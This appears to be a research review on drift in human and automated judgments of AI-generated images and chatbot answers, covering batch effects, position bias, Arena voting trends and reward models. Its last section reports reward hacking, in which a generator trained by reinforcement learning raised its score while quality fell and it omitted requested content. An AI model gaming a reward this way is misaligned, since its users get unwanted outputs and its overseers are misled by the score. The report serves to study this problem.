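Both batches span the same range of quality, from worst image to best, so the range part doesn't change. The image gets a 3 in the strong batch because three of the other four images are better, and a 4 in the weak batch because only one is better.

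*All set! Set effects on subjective ratings of various stimulus attributes* (Wagemans, Damiano and Van Geert, 2025) found effects of this kind in 1,839 people. The 810 images came from nine categories, including fractals, textures, art photographs and paintings. Some people rated 90 images from one category, while others rated a mixed set of 10 from each. In the mixed sets, low-scoring categories scored even lower and high-scoring categories scored even higher. The effect was larger for beauty, pleasure and interest than for order and complexity.

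This only partly fits range–frequency theory. People's scores varied less within single-category sets than within mixed ones. If they had adjusted completely to the set in front of them, they would have used as much of the scale for both. They seem to have remembered what pictures in general are like, even when they were looking only at textures.

A team that scores each generator's images in a separate batch would therefore probably underestimate the difference between a good generator and a bad one. Mixing the generators' images in each batch would give a fairer comparison.

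Ratings can also be less stable when people rate larger sets of images. Pombo and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the change between two ratings was 0.24 points when people rated one image at a time, 0.64 for sets of nine and 0.91 for sets of 75. People remember more of their answers in a small set, but the spread still grew with set size after the researchers estimated and removed the effect of memory. More time also passed between the two ratings in larger sets, which could explain some of the increase. High agreement on a short retest may therefore be a poor guide to how consistent labels from long sessions are.

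### Scores and choices from the same experts

Relative judgments should be less sensitive to the rest of the batch, because a shift that affects both pictures equally doesn't change which one people prefer. Kramer and Jones cite a 1987 experiment in which the ratings of two faces shown together moved closer to each other, while the pair's ratings as a whole moved away from those of the previous pair.

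Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts score and compare the same paintings. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings in three categories, with five experts and 50 paintings per category. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day rest, they compared 612 pairs from their category on the same five qualities, choosing A, B or a tie.

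Experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the items identically and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated, was 0.795 for rankings based on choices and 0.697 for those based on scores. One reason is that experts used the scale differently. Across experts, average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%.

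The comparison somewhat favors choices. For each quality, an expert scored a painting once but compared it with about 24 others, so the ranking from choices averages out more noise. The researchers therefore converted the scores into choices on the same 612 pairs and measured agreement one judgment at a time. Kappa was still higher for real choices (0.373) than for converted scores (0.306). Some of this advantage may come from the coarse scale, since two paintings with a score of 4 count as a tie even if the expert slightly preferred one. The experts also knew the paintings better when they compared them, because they had already scored them all.

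The experts spent about 108 hours comparing pairs and 7 hours giving scores. With a fixed budget, a team could collect scores from many more people, so it would have to consider whether pairwise choices are still better.

The experts were fairly consistent within a session. When they judged some pairs twice, with at least ten other pairs in between, they gave the same verdict 78% to 93% of the time. Neither this consistency nor the higher agreement between experts shows whether they would make the same choices months later.

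Zhao and colleagues used two different methods to convert the choices to scores on the 1-to-5 scale. For fixed points, they used paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on. The two methods' results differed by an average of 0.157 points with the fixed points and 0.282 without them. The experts could look at reference paintings for each score level throughout the scoring, which probably also made their standards steadier. For labels that a team wants to keep, it makes sense to collect mostly choices and add some scores made with fixed reference images.

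### Left or right

People comparing two images may favour one side of the screen, which is known as position bias. In the Chinese painting study, each expert picked painting A in 52.8% to 70.0% of judgments. This is evidence of position bias only if the better painting was equally likely to be A or B. Otherwise, experts may have picked A more often because it was more often the better painting.

People can prefer an image just because they notice it first. Stormer and Alvarez (2016) used a brief visual cue to draw people's attention to one of two faces, and people then judged that face more attractive. Stormer and Alvarez conclude that attention changed how the face looked, not just which answer people gave. On a labelling website, an image that loads first might gain a similar advantage.

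Developers can add position bias to the Bradley–Terry model with one extra term:

P(left preferred to right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_L − r_R + b))

Here r_L and r_R are the scores of the left and right images, and b is the advantage of being on the left. If people choose the left of two equally good images 70% of the time, b is 0.85. This is an extreme case, based on the highest figure in the painting study.

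Suppose image A is better than B by 1 point, and people choose A 86% of the time when it is on the left and 54% when it is on the right. If A appears on each side half the time, people choose it 70% of the time overall, and a model that ignores position estimates a gap of 0.85 points, so the bias weakens the measured preference without reversing it. If A is always on the left, the model estimates a gap of 1.85 points. If a team always puts its new generator on the left, the new generator will seem 0.85 points better even if it is no better than the old one.

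### What order and batches do to stored labels

Showing each rater the pictures in a different random order turns the effect of the previous picture mostly into noise. Kramer and Pustelnik estimate that each extra point of attractiveness in one face lowers the next face's rating by 0.14 points. The faces' attractiveness had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so in random order the typical shift is 0.11 points, up or down. Averaged over 20 raters, it is about 0.025 points. But if everyone sees the faces in the same order, every rater scores a face 0.21 points lower when it follows one that is 1.5 points above average.

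Shuffling pictures within a batch doesn't remove the batch's effect on their scores. If every rater scored one generator's images together, the other images in the batch affected each score. The scores may still rank that generator's images correctly, but they are not safe to compare with scores from another batch.

Batch effects can also look like drift. Suppose people score an image among the weak outputs of January's generator, then again among the stronger outputs of October's. By range–frequency theory, its score could fall from 4 to 3 even though nobody's taste has changed. Anchor items have the same problem if the images around them improve. To tell the two explanations apart, a team could have one group score the anchor items among January's images while another group scores them among October's. If the scores differ between the groups, the cause is the surrounding images.

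To correct for these effects later, a team needs records that many datasets leave out:

| What to record | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| Labeller and session | Separating a labeller's harshness or generosity from the quality of the images |
| Every image shown, in order, including practice and skipped images | Estimating the effect of the previous image and of repeated exposure |
| Every answer and its time | Estimating the effect of the previous answer and finding breaks |
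| When each image appeared and disappeared | Checking whether viewing time changes the direction of the effect |
| Batch, prompt and generator | Working out what the labeller was comparing the image with |
| Side of the screen, and which image loaded first | Estimating position bias |
| Instructions, scale and reference images | Finding changes in the standard that labellers were asked to use |

With these records, an analyst can fit a model that includes the image, the labeller and the previous image, then subtract the estimated effect of the previous image. Other people's average score is a better measure of the previous image's quality than the labeller's own last answer, which can create a false contrast when the labeller goes through generous periods.

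Records of how images were shown are enough to correct for order and context only if those conditions varied. If image A always came after image B, an analyst can't tell whether A scored low because it was poor or because B made it look worse. An estimate of the effect from other data would help, but the direction of the effect depends on viewing time and on how similar the images are, so using an estimate from a face experiment would be risky. The team would need to collect some new labels with A in other positions.

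## Records of changing verdicts on unchanged items

Most experiments on order and exposure last a single session. Testing whether people's standards change over months requires a long record of judgments on unchanged items. One very large record of this kind exists, but it concerns text. In that record, voters' absolute judgments became steadily harsher over 15 months, while their relative judgments held steady for at least the last seven months. The available records for pictures are much weaker, because the pictures changed along with the people judging them.

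### A million blind votes on unchanged models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two models, and votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Picking a winner is a relative judgment, while "both are bad" is an absolute one. The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations can't affect it.

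Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. The researchers therefore kept only dated versions that vendors publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, and downloadable models whose weights don't change. This left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, on 2,231 pairs of models. The researchers then compared each pair only with itself:

chance of "both are bad" = constant for the pair + β × months since May 2023

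The constant accounts for how good the two models are, and β is the average change per month. Without the constant, the share of "both are bad" votes could rise just because weaker models had joined the site.

The models stayed the same, but every visitor wrote a new prompt and got new answers, so harder prompts could produce the same rise as stricter voters.

### Harsher verdicts, same winners

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast, it rose by 1.91 points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

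The site-wide rejection rate barely changed, because the models improved while voters became stricter. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score 78% against one from May 2023, yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. A team tracking only the overall rejection rate would have missed both changes.

Relative judgments showed no such trend in 2024. When voters picked a winner, the share who chose the stronger model changed by 0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points for the total change over those 7.4 months. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same period. The share of ties hardly changed, so the extra rejections came from people who would otherwise have picked a winner.

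A rising standard can explain this pattern. If q_A and q_B are how good the two answers seem, and r is the voter's standard, the voter rejects both when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

A voter who thinks two answers are worth 6 and 4 out of 10 will pick the first if their standard is 5. If their standard is 7, they will reject both, and the vote won't record that they still think the first is better. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend asking for a forced choice and a separate verdict on whether each answer is acceptable. Without the forced choice, the stable 2024 figure covers only voters who still picked a winner.

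The relative measure did change in 2023. In the first months, the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its May level, and from December onwards it stayed 4.1 to 6.0 points below. This fall is less certain than the later stability, because only about 105,000 of the votes date from 2023 and the earliest cover a small set of models. It would matter if it were real. If the stronger model's share dropped from 70% to 65%, for example, the gap between the models' Bradley–Terry scores would shrink from 0.85 to 0.62. Scores estimated from the old choices would still rank the two models correctly, but they would exaggerate the stronger model's lead by more than a third.

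### The same voters and the newcomers

A site's verdicts can also become harsher if enthusiasts leave and sceptics arrive. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared later votes with earlier ones from the same voter identifiers, using 24,508 identifiers that were active for at least a month. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same identifier judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points a month, but that estimate comes from only 11,642 votes, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 3.6. The rise therefore doesn't depend on a changing mix of voters.

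Later newcomers were also stricter than earlier ones. In the first recorded vote from each identifier, the likelihood of rejecting both answers rose by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. For the same pair of models, someone who first voted in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than someone who first voted in May 2023. Practice on the site can't easily explain this, but many newcomers had probably used better models elsewhere.

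The identifiers come from network addresses, so they don't always match individuals. Colleagues in one office might share an identifier, and a regular voter who switched networks would look like a newcomer. Such mismatches probably don't explain the whole rise among newcomers, because in any given month, votes from people with at least ten earlier votes were only 2.56 points more likely to be "both are bad".

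Laboratory experiments have found that a good picture can make the next one look worse. The researchers checked for a similar effect and found that voters were not harsher after seeing a strong model in their previous comparison. For each extra 100 points in that model's rating (a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%), the chance of a "both are bad" vote fell by 0.11 percentage points, which is not significant. Compared with their own other votes, people were slightly milder after seeing a strong model (−0.25 percentage points). The site chose the models, so voters' own preferences could not have produced this result. Whatever raised their standards seems to have worked gradually over many encounters.

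### Harder prompts, altered models or a new website

Other things changed over the 15 months, and Chen and colleagues tested whether they could account for the rise.

| Possible cause | Votes or method used in the check | Rise in "both are bad" per month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Adjusting for language, code, maths and seven difficulty tags | 1.63 points |
| | Only easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
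| | Only frequently recurring prompts | 1.61 (not significant) |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| | Only downloadable models | 2.12 |
| | Only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Only trends between the 11 major changes | 2.61 |
| | Only trends between all 56 changes | 1.03 |
| A surge in traffic in the last week | Leaving that week out | 1.56 |

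The evidence on prompts is the weakest, because the public data contain no prompt or answer text. People who learn what AI can do may ask harder questions in ways that the seven tags do not record. The recorded features of prompts and conversations explain only about 2% of the variation in verdicts on the same pair. The researchers calculate that the rise would disappear if a full set of features explained 23%, assuming that the unrecorded features were as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones. If the full set explained 10%, a rise of 0.98 points a month would remain. Harder prompts could account for part of the rise, but to account for all of it, the unrecorded features would have to explain much more of the variation than the recorded ones do.

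A company can change a model's hidden instructions or its limit on answer length without changing its weights. Only 8 of the 40 models the researchers checked had stable answer lengths, but verdicts on those 8 also became harsher. Changes to the web page seem an unlikely cause, because the share of "both are bad" votes moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points at major page changes and by the same amount at 36 comparison dates away from them.

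### Other models as anchors

If verdicts on all models shift together, a team can measure the shift on some models and subtract it from the verdicts on others. Chen and colleagues did this for 18 models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the month-to-month change using only pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted this change from the verdicts on pairs that did.

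Suppose "both are bad" votes on one model's pairs rise from 15% in February to 24% in July, while the share on all other pairs rises by 8 points. Subtracting those 8 points gives an adjusted July figure of 16%, so most of the model's apparent decline disappears.

Before the adjustment, "both are bad" verdicts rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. The adjustment cut that average by 86%, to 0.19. Verdicts still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one, so the method is less reliable for individual models than on average.

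This result doesn't show that the voters caused the shift, because the subtraction would also have removed any effect of prompts becoming harder for every model. A team can compare models across months without knowing the cause, but needs to know it to tell whether people's standards changed.

A stored picture is a stricter anchor item than one of Arena's models because it stays exactly the same, while a model writes a new answer each time. Image teams could use the same method to audit old labels, provided that familiarity and the surrounding pictures don't change how people judge the anchors.

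### A research idea rated twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate descriptions of research ideas in two waves, a median of 23 days apart. In each wave, each participant rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea taken from a recent paper in their field. The text of the human-written idea was the same both times, which participants did not know in advance. Participants gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated eight qualities, such as originality and clarity.

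Between the waves, the team adjusted an automatic evaluator to match the first wave's scores, then used it to choose the AI ideas for the second wave. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the AI ideas in the first wave. The score for the unchanged human idea also rose, by 0.44 points. When the team subtracted each participant's change on the human idea from their change on the AI ideas, they found a loss of 0.16 points instead of a gain. They concluded that the apparent improvement came from drift in the participants' standards.

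The study illustrates well why anchor items matter, but its evidence for drift is weak. The rise of 0.44 is not statistically significant (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01). After the correction, the change in the AI ideas' scores could be anywhere from −0.77 to +0.45, so the evaluator may really have chosen better ideas.

Each participant had only one anchor idea, and individual scores for it were noisy. The changes between waves had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the average change across 63 people had a standard error of 0.28. With four anchor ideas per person and independent errors, the standard error would be 0.14, small enough to clearly distinguish a rise of 0.44 from noise.

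The AI ideas provide a rough second check. Of the six AI ideas each person rated, an average of 2.78 appeared in both waves. Among the ideas that appeared in only one wave, those in the second scored 0.57 points higher than those in the first. The overall gain was only 0.29, so the scores of the repeated ideas must have hardly changed on average, assuming the gain on new ideas didn't depend on how many were repeats. If participants had become more generous about everything, those scores should have risen too. The rise for the human idea may therefore have been noise, or something specific to that idea.

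Zhang and colleagues also found no significant change in how much weight participants gave to each of the eight qualities in their overall scores. This fits the stable relative judgments on Arena, because people who keep the same priorities should rank ideas in much the same order even if all their scores go up. However, three weeks is a short time for priorities to change.

### Why standards rise in one place and fall in another

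Arena's voters became stricter, while the Duke researchers, if they changed at all, became more generous. The same psychological process could produce both results. According to adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964, people judge things against a reference point based on their past experience. Arena's voters kept seeing better models, so their reference point would have risen. The Duke researchers saw AI ideas that they rated well below the human one, so their reference point might have fallen, making the human idea look better the second time.

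Zhang and colleagues list this among several possible explanations, but their study can't isolate it. The average quality of the ideas just before the human one did not predict its score. Familiarity is another possible cause, since the participants had more practice with the questions and read the same idea twice, whereas Arena's voters got new answers every time.

Ratings can also rise because people don't want to hurt anyone. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) found that the share of freelancers receiving five stars from employers in an online labour market grew from 33% to 85% in six years. To see whether the work had improved, they trained a model on early reviews to predict the stars from the written comments, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become more positive, but this accounted for less than half of the rise in stars. Employers who called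 the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

The labour market also collected private ratings for a time, and these fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose. Private ratings started to rise too when the company began showing their averages to future employers, even though workers couldn't tell which employer had given which rating. Filippas and colleagues suggest that employers didn't want to damage workers' prospects. As ratings rise, a low one does more harm, so people become even less willing to give it.

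People who score unnamed AI images have little reason to worry about hurting anyone, but their ratings could still drift with practice. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) describes another labour-market rating form, where average scores on new questions did not visibly rise over 90 days. But among clients who rated often, scores may have risen by a full point after 100 ratings. Professional annotators can give 100 ratings in a morning, so a team should check for drift within each annotator's work as well as across months.

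ZEW's *More High-Star Ratings in Product Reviews* also reports inflation, based on comparing stars with written reviews. Across more than five million online product reviews, star ratings rose while the quality buyers described stayed the same. A similar check would be possible for pictures if labellers wrote a short reason for each score, although their use of words might also change.

### Ratings on photography and art sites

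Ratings rose sharply in 2001 and 2002 on Photo.net, a site where photographers rate each other's pictures. In a forum thread, *Feedback Requested on Normalizing Ratings*, the site's editor reported that the average had risen from a little over 5 out of 10 to over 7 in about a year. A photo with an average of 8.5 would have made the top 40 the previous year, but could no longer do so.

Changes to the site's rules, rather than a greater liking for the photographs, probably caused much of the rise. *Revenge rating and tweak critique at photo.net* (Reagle, 2013) reports that in August 2001 the site began showing who had given each rating, and friends then traded high scores. The site also required a written comment with any score below 5.

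The editor first thought of adding two points to year-old ratings, then realised that the spread of scores had shrunk as well. A common solution is to convert each rating to a standard score:

z = (rating − average for the period) / standard deviation for the period

The editor roughly estimated that the average rating had risen from 5 to 7.5 and the standard deviation had fallen from 1.5 to 0.75. By those estimates, a new rating of 9 is two standard deviations above average, equivalent to an old rating of 8. Subtracting only the change in the average would have turned the 9 into a 6.5.

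Researchers make similar corrections to other datasets. *When Sheep Shop* (2018) standardises beer ratings by website and year, because the average rose and the spread shrank from year to year. *Towards Artistic Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2023) adjusts votes from a monthly art contest by each month's average. It notes that the quality of the entries or the voters' preferences may differ between months.

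These corrections assume that the typical item is equally good in every period. That may be reasonable for beer, but not for AI-generated images. If the average score rises from 3 to 4 because the generator has improved, standardising the scores within each period sets both averages to 0 and hides the improvement.

One photo.net member suggested that everyone rate the same 20 to 50 pictures, ranging from terrible to superb, to correct for differences between raters. Repeating the exercise each year would also have measured drift in their ratings. Another member warned that averages might change because strict raters had become less active, or because people had grown bored of rating dull photos.

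AVA, a dataset that developers have used to train models of image aesthetics, contains photographs and ratings copied in 2012 from an online contest site that began in 2002. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) explains that people voted on each photo in relation to a topic, such as skyscapes, so scores are comparable within a topic but not between topics. An analyst who plotted average scores over those ten years could also mistake a change of topics for a change in taste.

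Popularity counts also depend on when people post. In the Reddit data in *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (2017), the average score seemed to rise over the years. In a forum for cute animals, it was about 64 for posts made at 6 a.m. and 93 for those made at 7 a.m. The researchers therefore compared only posts made at about the same time. This is fairer, but it leaves out comparisons between posts from different years, so the data can't show whether people would now prefer an older post to a newer one.

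### Reactions to the look of AI images

Many people say they can recognise AI images and have grown tired of them. Showing a change in taste would require judgments of the same images from early on and from later, which the available records lack. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) tracks the attention that AI images received on Pixiv, a site for sharing illustrations, in 2022 and 2023, but both the images and the viewers changed over that period.

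In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025, although only 13 took part in the last two years. The painters first resisted AI, then used it for practical reasons, and later thought more critically about it. Their early excitement gave way to fatigue. They also worried about copyright and their jobs, so a painter could turn against AI images without finding any particular picture uglier.

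Attitudes may still affect which picture people prefer. Chen (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human, then named a favourite. AI had generated 26 of the pictures. Among people with the most positive view of AI art, 60% of favourites were AI-generated, compared with 47% among those with the most negative view. The two groups may always have had different tastes, and a single survey can't show a trend. But if negative attitudes do make people less likely to choose AI images, people's choices between the same pictures could change as public opinion changes.

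### What these records can show about cause

Holding the model pair fixed on Arena rules out many explanations, but doesn't show what made voters harsher. The average rating of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line, with a correlation of 0.99 with calendar time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months, such as media coverage or the use of AI at work, would fit the data as well as the rise in ratings does. The arrivals of individual top models don't identify the cause either. "Both are bad" votes rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived, but fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo did.

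The votes also don't show whether people raised their standards or started looking more closely, which affects whether old image labels can be reused. If people simply expect more of every picture, their old choices between two pictures still hold. But if they have learned to notice unnatural skin or misplaced shadows, they might now reject a picture they once chose over one without those flaws.

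To test the cause, Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest having people use stronger or weaker AI, then judge the same saved pairs of answers, with a follow-up to see how long any effect lasts. If researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, a difference in their verdicts would show that exposure to better AI changes standards. The same design would work with saved pictures. Repeating the Arena analysis on newer votes could show whether standards have kept rising since August 2024, when the existing data end.

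### Would choices between pictures be as stable?

Choices between pictures should still hold if people become stricter overall, as choices between chatbot answers seem to have done in 2024. They are less safe to reuse if people change their minds about which qualities matter.

Suppose someone judges pictures by gloss and realism, giving each a weight of 1. Picture A scores 3 for gloss and 1 for realism, while picture B scores 1 and 2. A's total is 4 and B's is 3, so the Bradley–Terry model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. If the person then tires of gloss and its weight falls to 0.4, A's total drops to 2.2 and B's to 2.4. A's chance is now 45%, so an old label favoring A no longer matches the person's more likely choice.

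This kind of change may be more common for pictures than for chatbot answers. An answer with a factual error or broken code is worse by almost anyone's standard, and that is unlikely to change with fashion. Preferences among pictures depend more on personal taste, and people can tire of a style once it is everywhere.

The Arena result might also hide such changes, because it combines many pairs of models. If voters had come to prefer short answers, some stronger models would have gained votes and others lost them, and the overall share could have stayed the same. An image team could miss a change in taste in the same way if it tracked only how often the better generator won. The team would need to check pairs in which only one picture is glossy separately.

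## Old labels tested on new image generators

Image shift, a change in the pictures, can make old labels less useful even if nobody's taste changes. Automatic judges seem less accurate on pictures newer than the judges themselves. It is less clear how much old labels harm a new generator trained on them. In the most direct comparison, newer labels gave better results by one AI judge's scores and worse results by another's.

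### Why better pictures are harder to rank

Suppose that malformed hands decided most choices between the old pictures, and lighting decided very few. A reward model might learn

score = −2 × (malformed hands) + 0.1 × (natural light)

where each feature counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not. If only one of two pictures has malformed hands and the light is the same, the gap is 2, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the other picture an 88% chance of being chosen. Now take two new pictures with good hands, only one of which has natural light. The gap is 0.1, so the model gives the naturally lit picture a 52% chance, even if people would choose it 73% of the time. The old labels were correct, but they contained little information about light.

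If fine detail in the old pictures often came with distortion, a reward model may also learn to penalize detail itself and score a sharp new picture below a smooth one. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) reports a similar problem in existing reward models, which tend to give pictures lower scores for features of high quality.

### A test that doesn't depend on taste

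GenEval, a test from 2023, checks whether a generator drew what the prompt asked for. Software finds the objects in each picture, then checks their number, colour and position. Whether a picture contains three clocks has little to do with taste, so GenEval can show what happens when the pictures change but people's standards probably don't.

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgments of pictures from eight generators. The table shows seven of these generators, and the text below it explains how the last column was calculated.

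| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Gap | Gap expected from a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 14.7 |

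Kamath and colleagues conclude that GenEval has drifted away from human judgment. But the gap would have grown even if the software had stayed equally accurate. When GenEval came out, it matched people's verdicts on 83% of pictures. If it is always wrong about 17% of pictures, whether they are correct or not, then

gap = 0.17 × (2 × human score − 1)

with the human score as a fraction. A weak generator makes many wrong pictures, so wrongly passed and wrongly failed ones roughly cancel out. A strong generator makes few wrong pictures, so nearly all the errors lower its score. This accounts for most of the pattern in the table.

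It doesn't explain the order of the best generators. People ranked Gemini first, but GenEval ranked it behind both Qwen-Image and Bagel, so GenEval must have marked an unusually large share of Gemini's correct pictures as wrong. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, GenEval's object detector missed the dining table in one of Bagel's pictures. The detector had been trained on photographs that usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar problem with another new system. Of 227 pictures that GenEval had marked as wrong, GPT-5.5 judged 190 correct.

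Kamath and colleagues found stronger evidence of image shift when they used three vision-language models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025, as judges. They measured how often each judge scored a correct picture above an incorrect one, a measure that doesn't depend on how many pictures are correct. Each judge did well on generators older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones. Newer generators may make subtler mistakes, but that alone wouldn't explain why each judge's decline began with generators released after it.

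The decline was smaller when the judge answered a separate question about each object, attribute and relation instead of one question about the whole prompt. Labels for specific faults might therefore stay more reliable than overall preference labels when the images come from new generators, although this experiment tested only factual questions.

### New kinds of requests

Prompts go out of date as well. For *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 31,000 prompts from social media posts about the image generator in GPT-4o. People asked it to translate product labels and to make receipts with a particular total. Older collections often contain lists of keywords written for Stable Diffusion, such as "colorful stars, galaxies, space, artstation". A reward model trained on people's choices between images made from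 those prompts has little data on how people judge an image of a receipt.

On editing tasks from the new collection, GPT-4o's relative lead over a leading open model was 3.2 times as large as on an earlier test. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers found the prompts, because people are more likely to post a generator's successes than its failures.

The scores also came from AI judges, which agreed poorly with people. When five experts ranked the outputs of eight generators, the rank correlations between the AI judges and the experts were only 0.05 to 0.12. The experts agreed with each other moderately well (Kendall's W was 0.49), so differences in taste among them don't fully explain the low correlations.

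### Older reward models on newer pictures

*HPSv3* gives the most direct evidence on preference models, testing a series of them on two sets of human choices. The older set, HPDv2, covers generators up to Stable Diffusion 2.0. The newer set, HPDv3, adds pictures from later generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, as well as high-quality photographs. The table shows how often each model picked the same picture as people did, where guessing would give 50%.

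| Model | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 65.1% | 48.6% | 16.5 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 76.8% | 59.9% | 16.9 |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% | 15.4 |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% | 14.2 |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 65.3% | 18.0 |
| MPS | 83.5% | 64.3% | 19.2 |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% | 8.5 |

PickScore, which was trained on the 2023 Pick-a-Pic choices, still picked the picture people preferred about two times in three. The age of its labels explains only part of its 14.2-point drop. Even HPSv3, which was trained on choices like those in the newer set, lost 8.5 points, so the newer pairs seem to be harder. Subtracting those 8.5 points leaves a drop of 6 to 11 points for the models trained on older labels.

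The labels may explain little of even that remainder. When the researchers trained a CLIP model, the same kind that PickScore uses, on the new labels, it scored 63.5% on the newer pictures, slightly below PickScore.

| Underlying model | Labels from Pick-a-Pic | Labels for HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 65.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Not tested | 76.9% |

The new labels did not improve the small model, so HPSv3's lead depends heavily on its larger one. The researchers used the same training settings for both models, which may not have suited CLIP, the smaller one. Training the larger model on Pick-a-Pic would supply the missing comparison and show how much the new labels contributed.

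Older reward models do better at ranking whole generators, because averaging over many pictures removes some of their errors. PickScore's ranking of 11 generators had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ranking, compared with 0.94 for HPSv3's. But the 11 ranged from Stable Diffusion 2.0 to much better recent systems. PickScore was less accurate at ranking those in the middle, and HPSv2 gave three good generators the same score. An old reward model may therefore be good enough to reject a poor generator but not to choose between two strong ones.

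A year later, HPSv3's own labels needed an update. *HPSv3++* (2026) adds 212,000 choices between pictures from a newer generator. It reaches 86.7% on HPDv3, though this may partly reflect a change in training method.

### Training FLUX.2 with old and new labels

A reward model that is often wrong about single pairs might still be useful for training. Ban and colleagues tested this by training FLUX.2-dev, an open image generator, by reinforcement learning with each of two reward models: PickScore and their own model, which they fitted to recent Arena votes.

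In their full recipe, preference is only one of three rewards. For the second, an AI judge answers about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt on whether the picture contains what the user asked for. The third uses another checklist to penalize unwanted additions, but only for prompts that leave little creative freedom. The researchers trained a second version with extra checks against known faults, then averaged the weights of the two trained generators.

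Two AI judges compared the trained generators with the original FLUX.2 on 1,000 prompts. A win rate above 0.5 means that training helped.

| Training | PickScore, judged by Gemini | Arena model, judged by Gemini | PickScore, judged by GPT-5.4 | Arena model, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward alone | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.517 | 0.417 |
| With both checklists | 0.581 | 0.642 | 0.611 | 0.561 |
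| Full recipe | 0.626 | 0.660 | 0.623 | 0.572 |

With the full recipe, the Arena reward model did better by 3.4 points when Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge, and PickScore did better by 5.1 points when GPT-5.4 was. The 95% intervals overlap for Gemini's figures but not for GPT-5.4's. The average across the two judges is 0.62 for both reward models. On this evidence, labels from 2023 were about as useful as much newer ones when combined with the checklists.

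In blind votes, visitors to Arena rated the trained FLUX.2 model 69 points above the original, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 60%. The recipe as a whole therefore works. Separate human ratings of the PickScore and Arena versions could settle the disagreement, but there are none.

AI judges can overstate or understate the difference between image generators. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared single pictures from a generator trained by reinforcement learning with the best of 16 pictures from the generator without that training. People judged the trained generator's pictures correct more often, by 5.5 percentage points. The difference was about twice as large with a judge based on object detection, and there was none with a vision-language model.

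### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when training raises a generator's score in ways that people don't value. FLUX.2 made 24 pictures for each prompt, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. When preference was the only reward, the score kept rising while picture quality levelled off and then fell. With both reward models, the generator increasingly left out parts of the prompt.

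Ban and colleagues attribute this to using one overall score, which lets a more attractive picture make up for a missing object. Recent labels didn't prevent the problem. On a second generator, Ideogram 4, training on the preference reward alone gave win rates of 0.334 with PickScore and 0.266 with the Arena model, with Gemini as the judge. GPT-5.4 also gave the Arena version the lower win rate.

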